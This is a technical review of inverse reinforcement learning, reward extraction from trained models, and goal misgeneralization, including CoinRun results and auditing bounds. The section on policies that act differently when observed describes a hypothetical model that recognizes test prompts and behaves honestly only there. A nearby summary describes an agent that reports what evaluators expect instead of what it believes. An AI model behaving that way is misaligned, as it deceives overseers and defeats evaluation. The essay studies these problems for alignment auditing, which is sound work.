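*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) compares three ways of choosing a policy for a new environment when many rewards fit the old behaviour. One, used by most methods, is to pick any reward that fits, which may be the wrong one. Another is the worst-case method, which minimizes the largest loss over all the rewards that fit and whose values lie within fixed limits, for example between −1 and 1. This problem is generally hard to solve, and the choice of limits can affect the answer.

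An averaging method minimizes the average loss over the set of rewards, which only requires planning with the average reward. This is because the best achievable return under each reward doesn't depend on which policy we choose, and a policy's average return over many rewards equals its return under the average reward.

The average depends on the prior, though, and a uniform prior isn't neutral. Lazzati and Metelli show that if we draw rewards uniformly between −1 and 1, some policies are optimal more often than others before we see any behaviour. They construct priors that make every policy equally likely and give formulas for the average reward. Brown and Niekum's prior is uniform over feature weights, so it could favour some policies too.

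### Reward Learning with Pessimism

For an expert who maximizes return, each choice of V and A in the formula r(s,a) = V(s) − E[V(s′)] − A(s,a) gives one feasible reward. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, estimate this formula from recorded episodes. Their algorithm, Reward Learning with Pessimism (RLP), estimates the next states and the expert's actions by counting, then subtracts a penalty from the reward to cover the likely errors in both. The penalty shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of times the data include action a in state s.

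With high probability, the estimated reward is then no higher than the feasible reward with the same V and A, for every state and action. To see why this helps, let r be that feasible reward, r̂ the estimate, π* the best policy for r and π̂ the best policy for r̂. Suppose the estimate understates the return of π* by at most ε. Then

return of π̂ under r ≥ return of π̂ under r̂ ≥ return of π* under r̂ ≥ return of π* under r − ε

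The first step holds because r̂ never exceeds the true reward, and the second because π̂ is optimal for r̂. So planning with r̂ loses at most ε in value.

The number of episodes needed grows with the number of states, 1/ε², and a coverage coefficient like the one for preference data. Zhao and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better, at least when there are no more states than actions.

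The guarantee applies to whichever V and A the user picks. If both are zero, the formula gives a reward of zero everywhere, which is feasible but useless. RLP therefore protects against estimation error in a reward the user has already chosen, but doesn't help the user choose between feasible rewards.

### PIRLO

*Offline Inverse RL* applies pessimism to the feasible set itself. Its algorithm, PIRLO (Pessimistic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Offline data), assumes that the expert always takes the same action in a given state at a given step. It estimates how the environment works, then considers every environment that is plausible given the data. From these environments it builds an inner set of rewards that make the expert optimal in all of them, and an outer set of rewards that do so in at least one. With high probability, the true feasible set contains the inner set and lies within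 the outer set.

To test a candidate reward, PIRLO computes the highest and lowest Q-value of each action over the plausible environments. This makes the inner set slightly smaller and the outer set slightly larger, so the guarantee still holds. There are three possible results:

| Comparison | Conclusion about the candidate reward |
|---|---|
| The expert's action at its lowest is at least as good as every alternative at its highest, in all states the expert visits | feasible |
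| The expert's action at its highest is worse than some alternative at its lowest, in at least one such state | not feasible |
| Neither | the data can't settle it |

A user can run PIRLO's check on the output of any inverse reinforcement learning method. If the reward passes, the expert's behaviour is, with high probability, exactly optimal for it. RLP guarantees only a small planning error, and its penalized reward may not itself be feasible. But many rewards pass PIRLO's check. For example, a reward of 0 for the expert's actions and −1 for all others makes any expert optimal, whatever the expert wanted.

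PIRLO also needs data on actions that the expert avoids. If we have only the expert's episodes, every reward in the inner set gives the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any other action in that state. Suppose the cleaning robot gets a reward of -0.1 for recharging and 0 for cleaning with a flat battery. It recharges because that lets it get more reward later. But we never see what happens when it cleans with a flat battery, and that could lead to even more reward, so we can't confirm that the true reward belongs in the inner set. Once we know where the avoided actions lead, the inner set can include the true reward.

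### Pessimistic values during imitation

Pessimism can also speed up inverse reinforcement learning. Many methods retrain the learner each time they adjust the reward, and each retraining can involve a long search. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) describes a branching tree in which the expert always goes left and the current reward wrongly gives a bonus at some other endpoint. An ordinary learner may have to try every path, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the depth of the tree.

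They argue that a pessimistic reward wouldn't prevent this search, because the learner still has to visit the other paths to discover that their rewards are low. Their method, HyIRL (hybrid inverse reinforcement learning), instead uses algorithms that assign low Q-values to actions outside the data. The data start with the expert's episodes and grow as the learner adds its own, so the learner also sees how to recover from its mistakes.

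The table shows the average number of training rounds each version needed to reach 90% of the expert's score and stay there for five rounds. The first row is a standard algorithm without pessimism, which was also given the expert's data. Each average covers three or four runs on simulated robots.

| Algorithm for retraining | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC (not pessimistic) | 148 | 92 | 597 | 113 |
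| CQL | 99 | 48 | 107 | 52 |
| IQL | 78 | 180 | 6 | 16 |
| AWAC | 141 | 12 | 22 | 16 |
| LB-SAC | 25 | 150 | 34 | 26 |

The pessimistic versions were faster in 14 of 16 cases, although AWAC's lead on Hopper is well within the noise. In a hard-to-explore maze, HyIRL with CQL reached 97% of the expert's performance, compared with 74% for behavioural cloning and 21% for SAC. When HalfCheetah had a 1% chance of a random action at each step, HyIRL reached 107%, SAC 100% and cloning 78%.

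These results show that pessimism about values reduces the exploration needed. They don't test whether the learned reward is accurate, and the method gives no bound on the reward's error. Wu and colleagues also warn that staying close to the expert may be a mistake if the learner can't copy the expert exactly, because it might need a different route to the same goal.

### When the demonstrator is a trained model

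With a human demonstrator, we don't know what the person would do in every state, where every action leads, or which feasible reward is the real one. If the demonstrator is a trained model whose probabilities we can read, the first problem nearly disappears, because we can put the model in any state we can construct, including ones it would never reach by itself.

Knowing the policy's exact action probabilities removes a large part of the error in some theoretical bounds. The bound in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* has one term for errors in the Q-function and another for errors in the estimated policy. The policy term carries a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. With exact probabilities, that term is zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li, Yang and Wang, 2023) recovers a reward from human choices and then plans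 pessimistically with it. Its bound contains a factor of e^H, where H is the number of steps, because the Q-values have to be estimated from observed choices. For ten steps, this factor is about 22,000. The paper assumes that one known action has a Q-value of zero in every state, so a model's exact log-probabilities would give the other Q-values directly. That would remove this source of error but not the uncertainty about the environment.

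Choosing the states in which to observe the expert also helps. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that if a policy has a substantial chance of a large loss, it has a substantial chance of choosing badly in at least one state, and that seeing the expert act in that state is guaranteed to provide at least a minimum amount of information. A model can answer thousands of such questions, more than a human expert may have time for.

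RLP and PIRLO define their feasible reward sets by assuming that the expert takes only optimal actions, but a language model gives almost every token some probability. If we count all of those tokens as the expert's choices, the only feasible rewards make every action equally good. We could treat the model's most likely action as its only choice, but this ignores how much more likely that action is than the others.

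Even then, neither bound is much use in plain text generation, where we know the environment exactly. RLP's penalty could be zero, and PIRLO's inner and outer sets would coincide. Both methods are more useful for an agent that browses websites or works with people, whose responses are uncertain. An auditor could use PIRLO to test whether the agent's behaviour is optimal for a proposed reward, such as the number of software tests passed, and a rejection would be informative. But real agents make mistakes, and a single clear mistake is enough to reject a reward. Lazzati and Metelli describe a looser feasible set for experts who fall short of the optimum by up to a chosen amount t. With a larger t, the test tolerates more suboptimal behaviour but also accepts more wrong rewards.

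Brown and Niekum's bound works better with a model than with a person, as long as the environment stays the same. Potential shaping shifts every policy's return equally, so it doesn't affect the loss. If we know the environment, c and the model's exact probabilities, every reward consistent with them gives the same loss, and the bound becomes exact at any α. In the example with responses A, B and C, a policy that always gives B loses 0.92 compared with one that always gives C, whatever constant we add to the rewards. The Alignment Auditor's posterior, inferred from samples of a model's outputs, could also supply the rewards, but the bound will be too low if the posterior is too narrow.

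In a new environment, exact probabilities aren't enough. In the earlier example with two actions, action 2 was better by 1 until the destinations were swapped. Suppose we know β and assign equal probability to all the rewards between 0 and 1 that fit the original behaviour. After the swap, the α-worst-case loss from choosing action 2 is 0.73 at α = 0.95, and more observations in the original environment can't reduce it. Averaged over these rewards, the two actions are equally good. Under the worst-case rule, we choose each with probability 1/2, which limits the expected loss to 0.5.

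Running the model in the swapped environment would answer the question, but then we would already know how the model behaves there. The bound would only help us judge whether another policy scores higher under the same reward.

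## Whether an extracted reward describes the policy's own goal

Brown and Niekum's bound estimates how much worse a learner does than a demonstrator, measured by the demonstrator's reward. If we extract a reward from a trained model and use it to judge the same model, the learner and the demonstrator are the same policy, so the difference is zero whatever the model does. We need other evidence to show that the reward describes a goal the model pursues.

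### The circularity argument

As noted in the discussion of PIRLO, any policy is optimal for a reward that gives 0 to the actions it takes and −1 to all others. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) uses this reward to prove that every policy is optimal for some reward. The proof applies equally to a robot that cleans, one that breaks the furniture and one that keeps driving into a wall. The log-ratio reward is a graded version of the same construction, since it also comes from the policy's own choices.

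The policy therefore already does as well as possible under its extracted reward. In the earlier example, training moved the probabilities of responses A, B and C from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Suppose someone trains another model on the opposite preferences, and it gives them 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. With β = 1, each model's log-ratio reward works out as follows:

| | Original model | Reversed model |
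|---|---|---|
| Reward of A | −0.92 | 0.47 |
| Reward of B | 0 | −0.69 |
| Reward of C | 0.92 | −1.39 |
| Average reward of the model's own responses | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Divergence penalty | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Reward minus penalty | 0 | 0 |
| Highest value any policy can reach | 0 | 0 |

If A is a harmful answer, the reversed model gives it 80% of the time and still gets the highest possible score.

Applying pessimism to this reward doesn't expose the problem. It lowers the bound on the policy's score only by the penalty we subtract, and as the reweighting formula showed, that penalty must already account for any reason to distrust A.

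The danger is in relying on an extracted reward where nobody has checked its fit. If we have a model's probabilities on a million prompts, we have its log ratios there. For a new prompt, we can run the model and observe its behaviour, or we can guess by extending the reward. Behaviour only partly identifies a reward, so many extensions agree on the million prompts but disagree on the new one.

### Coins at the end of the level

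The coin-collecting agent mentioned earlier shows how much this can matter. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents by PPO on CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 and nothing else earns a reward. They trained the agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly varied levels, but the coin was always next to the wall at the right-hand end, and reaching it ended the episode. When tested on levels with the coin in random places, the agents still dealt competently with the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

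Two simple rewards explain the training runs, one giving 10 for touching the coin and the other giving 10 for reaching the end of the level. The experiment used γ = 0.999, so a run that finishes in 200 steps has a return of 8.19 under both rewards, and a run that fails has a return of 0. Every training run is therefore equally likely under either reward, and an inverse reinforcement learning method given just these runs can favour one only through its prior or its choice of features. Another 200 million steps of the same training would not help, and neither would taking the lower of the two rewards, since they never differ on these runs.

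Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and that more randomization reduced it further. Those levels are the ones where the two rewards differ. In a maze version, the agent trained with cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it later went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. It still used the corner as a guide when the cheese could be anywhere in a region around it, until that region became quite large.

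The same ambiguity arises without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each example had two unknown values, which the model had to ask the user for. When they gave it "6 + 2", it asked "What's 6?" before answering. The ten examples were equally consistent with asking only for missing values and with always asking at least one question.

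### Policies that act differently when observed

In CoinRun, a researcher can move the coin and watch what the policy does. This kind of test is harder when a policy behaves differently under evaluation. Suppose a model can recognize test prompts, and admits its mistakes with probability 0.9 on those prompts and 0.1 on others. The reference policy admits mistakes with probability 0.5 on both. At β = 1, the log-ratio reward for admitting a mistake is 0.59 on test prompts and −1.61 on others.

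Both numbers are correct, and a reward that depends on whether the prompt looks like a test explains the model perfectly. But an auditor who samples only from tests recovers a reward for honesty. More test samples make the estimate more precise and shrink any uncertainty penalty, but they give no information about the −1.61.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a related result about training a model to report what it believes. Their example is an AI that answers questions about the weather from measurements. The developers see the measurements but not the sunshine, so their feedback can't depend directly on the sunshine. An honest agent reports its own best guess, while another agent predicts which answer the evaluators would mark as correct. If the evaluators are always right during training, both agents get perfect feedback.

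Two agents with different goals can give the same answers in training and different answers later. Suppose a wind gauge jams at zero and only the AI has noticed. An honest agent reports that it is probably windy, while an agent that simulates the evaluators reports no wind. Friedl and colleagues show that no training method that relies on feedback and depends only on the agent's behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. The proof concerns training, but extraction is also affected, because a reward inferred from the training answers fits both agents.

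### When a reward can fail to fit

The circularity argument depends on choosing the reward after seeing the policy, from a class large enough to fit anything. With a small enough class, most policies fit badly, so a good fit is evidence. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this idea into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better we can predict a policy by assuming that it pursues a given reward than by guessing at random:

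MEG = max over β of E[Σ (log π_β(a|s) − log(1/|A|))]

Here π_β is the soft-optimal policy for the candidate reward, with a uniform reference policy and temperature β, and |A| is the number of available actions. The sum runs over the policy's decisions, and E averages over the policy's own behaviour. Choosing the best β allows for agents that pursue the reward imperfectly and makes the result independent of the reward's scale. The result ranges from zero to log |A| per decision.

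MacDermott and colleagues consider a mouse whose cheese is equally likely to be on its left or its right. The candidate reward is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, so does the best-fitting soft-optimal policy. That policy's average log-probability is −0.50, against −0.69 for random guessing, so MEG is 0.19. If the mouse always gets the cheese, MEG is 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. MEG is also 0.69 if the mouse always avoids the cheese, because β can be negative. Armstrong and Mindermann described this ambiguity between pursuing a reward and avoiding its opposite.

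Suppose a mouse always turns right, wherever the cheese is. It gets the cheese half the time, so no reward for cheese predicts its moves better than chance, and MEG is zero. But if we allow rewards for the direction of movement, a reward for turning right predicts its moves perfectly, and MEG is 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed with respect to its own actions if the class of rewards is flexible enough. For this reason, they say it would not be very insightful to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs. The log-ratio reward is a reward for the text a model outputs, so the same objection applies to it.

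The rewards in the Alignment Auditor and *IR³* come from more limited classes, so they can fail to fit, and their accuracy is therefore some evidence about the policy's own goal. But these rewards also score text, so a good fit shows how training changed the model's writing, and many different goals could explain that change.

The reward that best fits a policy can also be the wrong one. MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in a small grid with a goal, a cliff and random wind. They enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four and computed the optimal policy each time. MEG for the true reward fell, because a larger goal is easier to reach. When they searched over a class of rewards represented by a neural network, MEG stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a reward for only those squares predicted its behavior better than the true reward did.

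Langosco and colleagues used a similar test to separate agents that pursue a goal from those that don't. They compared how well two sets of explanations predicted paths through a grid, one in which the agent tries to reach some target square and one in which it follows fixed rules about what to do in front of each type of cell. The test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy heading for the goal's old location was goal-directed, and the same for a policy that found the goal wherever it was. For a policy that moved at random until it came across a memorized path, the probability was 0.07. The test can therefore distinguish competent pursuit of a goal from confused behavior, but it can't show that the policy's goal is wrong unless someone specifies the intended goal.

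*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. The mouse that always turns right gives this view some support, since the mouse's score depends on which variables the observer chooses. I think this is more a reason to state the class of rewards before looking at the policy, and to test the result on new cases, than to give up measuring.

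### Prediction in new environments

A stronger test is to fix a reward, use it to predict what the policy will do in a new environment, and check the prediction. Moving the coin was such a test, and it ruled out the coin as the agent's goal. It could not distinguish "move right" from "go to the end wall", because both predict that the agent runs past the coin. Langosco and colleagues therefore built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and continued to the right every time, which favours "move right".

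PPO trains an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin had no discernible effect on them. The actor and the critic had therefore learned different goals, neither of which was the coin. A reward extracted from the critic's values would probably favor reaching the wall, while one extracted from the actor's choices would favor moving right.

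A wrong prediction of an agent's behaviour doesn't always mean that the extracted reward is wrong, because the agent's choices also depend on its beliefs. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that we know the agent's goal and that the agent correctly predicts the effect of each decision in its training environment. Even then, we often can't predict its decisions in other environments.

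Bellot and colleagues give an example in which an AI chooses between two treatments. Among the patients so far, 40% had good blood pressure. Treatment 1 worked for all of these and treatment 0 for half. Now a second drug gives every patient good blood pressure. Nobody has seen how either treatment works for the other 60% with good blood pressure, so the overall success rate could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.0 for treatment 1 and from 0.2 to 0.8 for treatment 0. The ranges overlap, and the researchers construct two sets of beliefs that match all the data but lead the AI to opposite choices.

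If 90% of the patients had already had good blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, the ranges would be 0.90 to 1.00 and 0.45 to 0.55, and we could be sure that the AI would not choose treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues prove that a condition of this kind is necessary and sufficient for ruling out a decision. The prediction is therefore more reliable when the new conditions were already common in the old environment.

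### Goals that persist through training

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) provides the best evidence that a simple reward can predict behaviour in new situations. Brown and Young trained agents to find an object with a particular colour and shape in small mazes. Twelve agents learned to find one object each. Another 96 learned to find one object, then trained in a second stage on a goal object from a set of eight. In both stages the maze contained only the goal object, so the agents never had to choose between objects.

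Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs from a set of 24 objects, some with colours or shapes that were new to the agents. They gave each object a score for each agent and used the Bradley–Terry formula to model the probability that the agent would choose one object over another. The model would fit an agent with inconsistent preferences badly, since 24 scores have to account for 276 pairs. Scores fitted on three quarters of the data correctly predicted, for 89.73% of the remaining pairs, which object an agent would reach more often.

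These scores are a kind of extracted reward, and they passed a test they could have failed. But the test required mazes with two objects. The training mazes contained no choices between objects, so the scores could not have come from those mazes.

The scores also differed from the latest training reward. Agents usually put more weight on shape than colour. They also kept valuing features of their first goal after training on a second goal that lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more and learned to value the new feature less.

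Brown and Young found that they could predict much of this from the training history alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, represents an agent by ten numbers, one for each colour or shape, and simulates how each training stage changes them. Training on an object raises its value to a fixed level and also raises the value of similar objects. For example, if the network weights a shared shape four times as heavily as a shared colour, training on a red cross gives a blue cross 4/5 of the red cross's value and a red ring 1/5.

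The full model has 57 constants fitted to 298 agents, some of them trained with distracting objects in the maze. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, it still predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so the model may not fully capture order effects. The experiments used one type of network in one type of maze, with a single training run per agent, so it is unclear how far the results carry over to language models.

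### Keeping several candidate rewards

When the evidence fits several rewards, an agent can keep all of them and act cautiously where they disagree. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried this on the coin problem. They trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the end, then let it explore 50 levels with randomly placed coins without giving it any rewards. A proprietary algorithm called ACE compared the new images with the labelled training images and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the end and one for getting the coin.

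They then trained one agent on the average of the two rewards. They trained another for 100,000 more steps on the correct reward, which a person picked after looking at an example image for each. The table shows how often each agent got the coin in 50,000 new levels.

| Agent | Levels where it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Fixed rule that always moves or jumps right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
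| Agent trained on the average of both rewards | 65.42% |
| Agent trained on the reward that the person picked | 71.70% |

The standard agent was barely better than the fixed rule, and the cautious agent closed part of the gap without any new information about the reward. A single choice by a person improved the result further, but the agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. Because ACE is proprietary, it is hard to judge how well it would find the right candidates in a less familiar problem.

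Averaging the two rewards is a mild form of caution. Taking the lower reward at each step would have failed here, because the agent gets the coin and reaches the end at different times, so the lower reward is always zero. Taking the lower of the two total returns would reward only runs in which the agent does both.

ACE derived both candidates from the reward labels in the training levels, not from the standard agent's behaviour. Armstrong and colleagues were therefore cautious about what the designers wanted, and they used that caution to train a better policy, not to describe the goal of the policy they already had.

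### A quantity worth bounding

An auditor who doubts a policy's goal needs two rewards with different roles. One is the goal that the policy may be pursuing, which predicts what it will do. The other is the designer's reward, which measures how good that conduct is. The useful bound is the lowest value of the designer's reward over all the goals that fit the evidence:

min over g in G of E[designer's return from π_g]

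G is the set of goals consistent with the evidence, π_g is how the policy would act in the new situation if it pursued g, and E averages over what might happen there.

Suppose a new CoinRun level has the coin 100 steps away, off the direct route, and the end 200 steps away. With γ = 0.999, the returns are:

| | If the goal is the coin | If the goal is the end | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training level, designer's reward | 8.19 | 8.19 | 8.19 |
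| New level, policy's own goal | 9.05 | 8.19 | 8.19 |
| New level, designer's reward | 9.05 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last row shows the problem. The results from Armstrong and colleagues give a rough bound for whole sets of levels. If a policy that always moves right stands in for an agent whose goal is to reach the end of the level, the bound on the standard agent's success rate is 55.50%. The standard agent's actual rate was slightly higher, at 59.13%. A more careful bound would also account for differences in skill.

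We can also look for the worst situation directly, without working out the policy's goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies training levels where pursuing a substitute goal does no harm, and "distinguishing" levels where it loses much of the true reward. Suppose 1% of training levels and 90% of later levels are distinguishing, and pursuing the substitute goal in those levels can lose more than 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ordinary training that gets within 0.02 of the best average reward may then produce a policy that loses more than 0.72 on average later, because pursuing the substitute goal lowers the average training reward by at most 0.01.

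The alternative is minimax regret, in which an adversary chooses the levels where the policy falls furthest short of the best possible return. A policy that ignores the cheese in a maze is then repeatedly trained on mazes with the cheese in unexpected places. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training gets within 0.02 of the lowest possible worst-case shortfall, the policy's shortfall is at most 0.02 under any mix of the available levels. In their experiments, existing methods based on this idea were more robust than ordinary training but still sometimes produced agents with the wrong goal.

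Each approach needs information that the policy's past behaviour doesn't contain. Minimax regret requires distinguishing levels to train in and a reliable reward in them, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in these unusual cases. The problem is deeper in the weather example, because developers can't directly score answers about things they can't observe.

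The bound over goals also requires the designer's reward to be reliable, though it doesn't require training the policy in the new situations. As the treatment example shows, it does require a model of those situations and of the agent's beliefs about them. Most importantly, it requires a limit on which goals belong in G. If G contains every reward that fits past behaviour, some of those rewards would lead to the worst possible conduct in any new situation, so the bound is always the lowest possible value.

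A prior over goals can supply that limit. Langosco and colleagues describe a Bayesian version in which the probability of each goal is proportional to its prior probability times how well it predicts the observed runs. In CoinRun, the coin and the end of the level predict the training runs equally well, so the runs don't change their relative probabilities. Suppose the prior gives the end 10% and the coin 90%. A bound that must hold with 95% probability has to allow for the end, while one that must hold with 85% probability can ignore it. More training data can't determine which confidence level is right.

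Training history could make the prior less arbitrary, if work like Brown and Young's extends to larger models. For example, it would be a reason to include goals from earlier training stages in G, as well as goals from the latest stage. Tests in new situations can then remove goals from G, as the test with a wall that agents could run through did. But if the model may be able to recognize tests, G also has to include goals that lead to good conduct only during tests, and passing more tests doesn't remove those goals.
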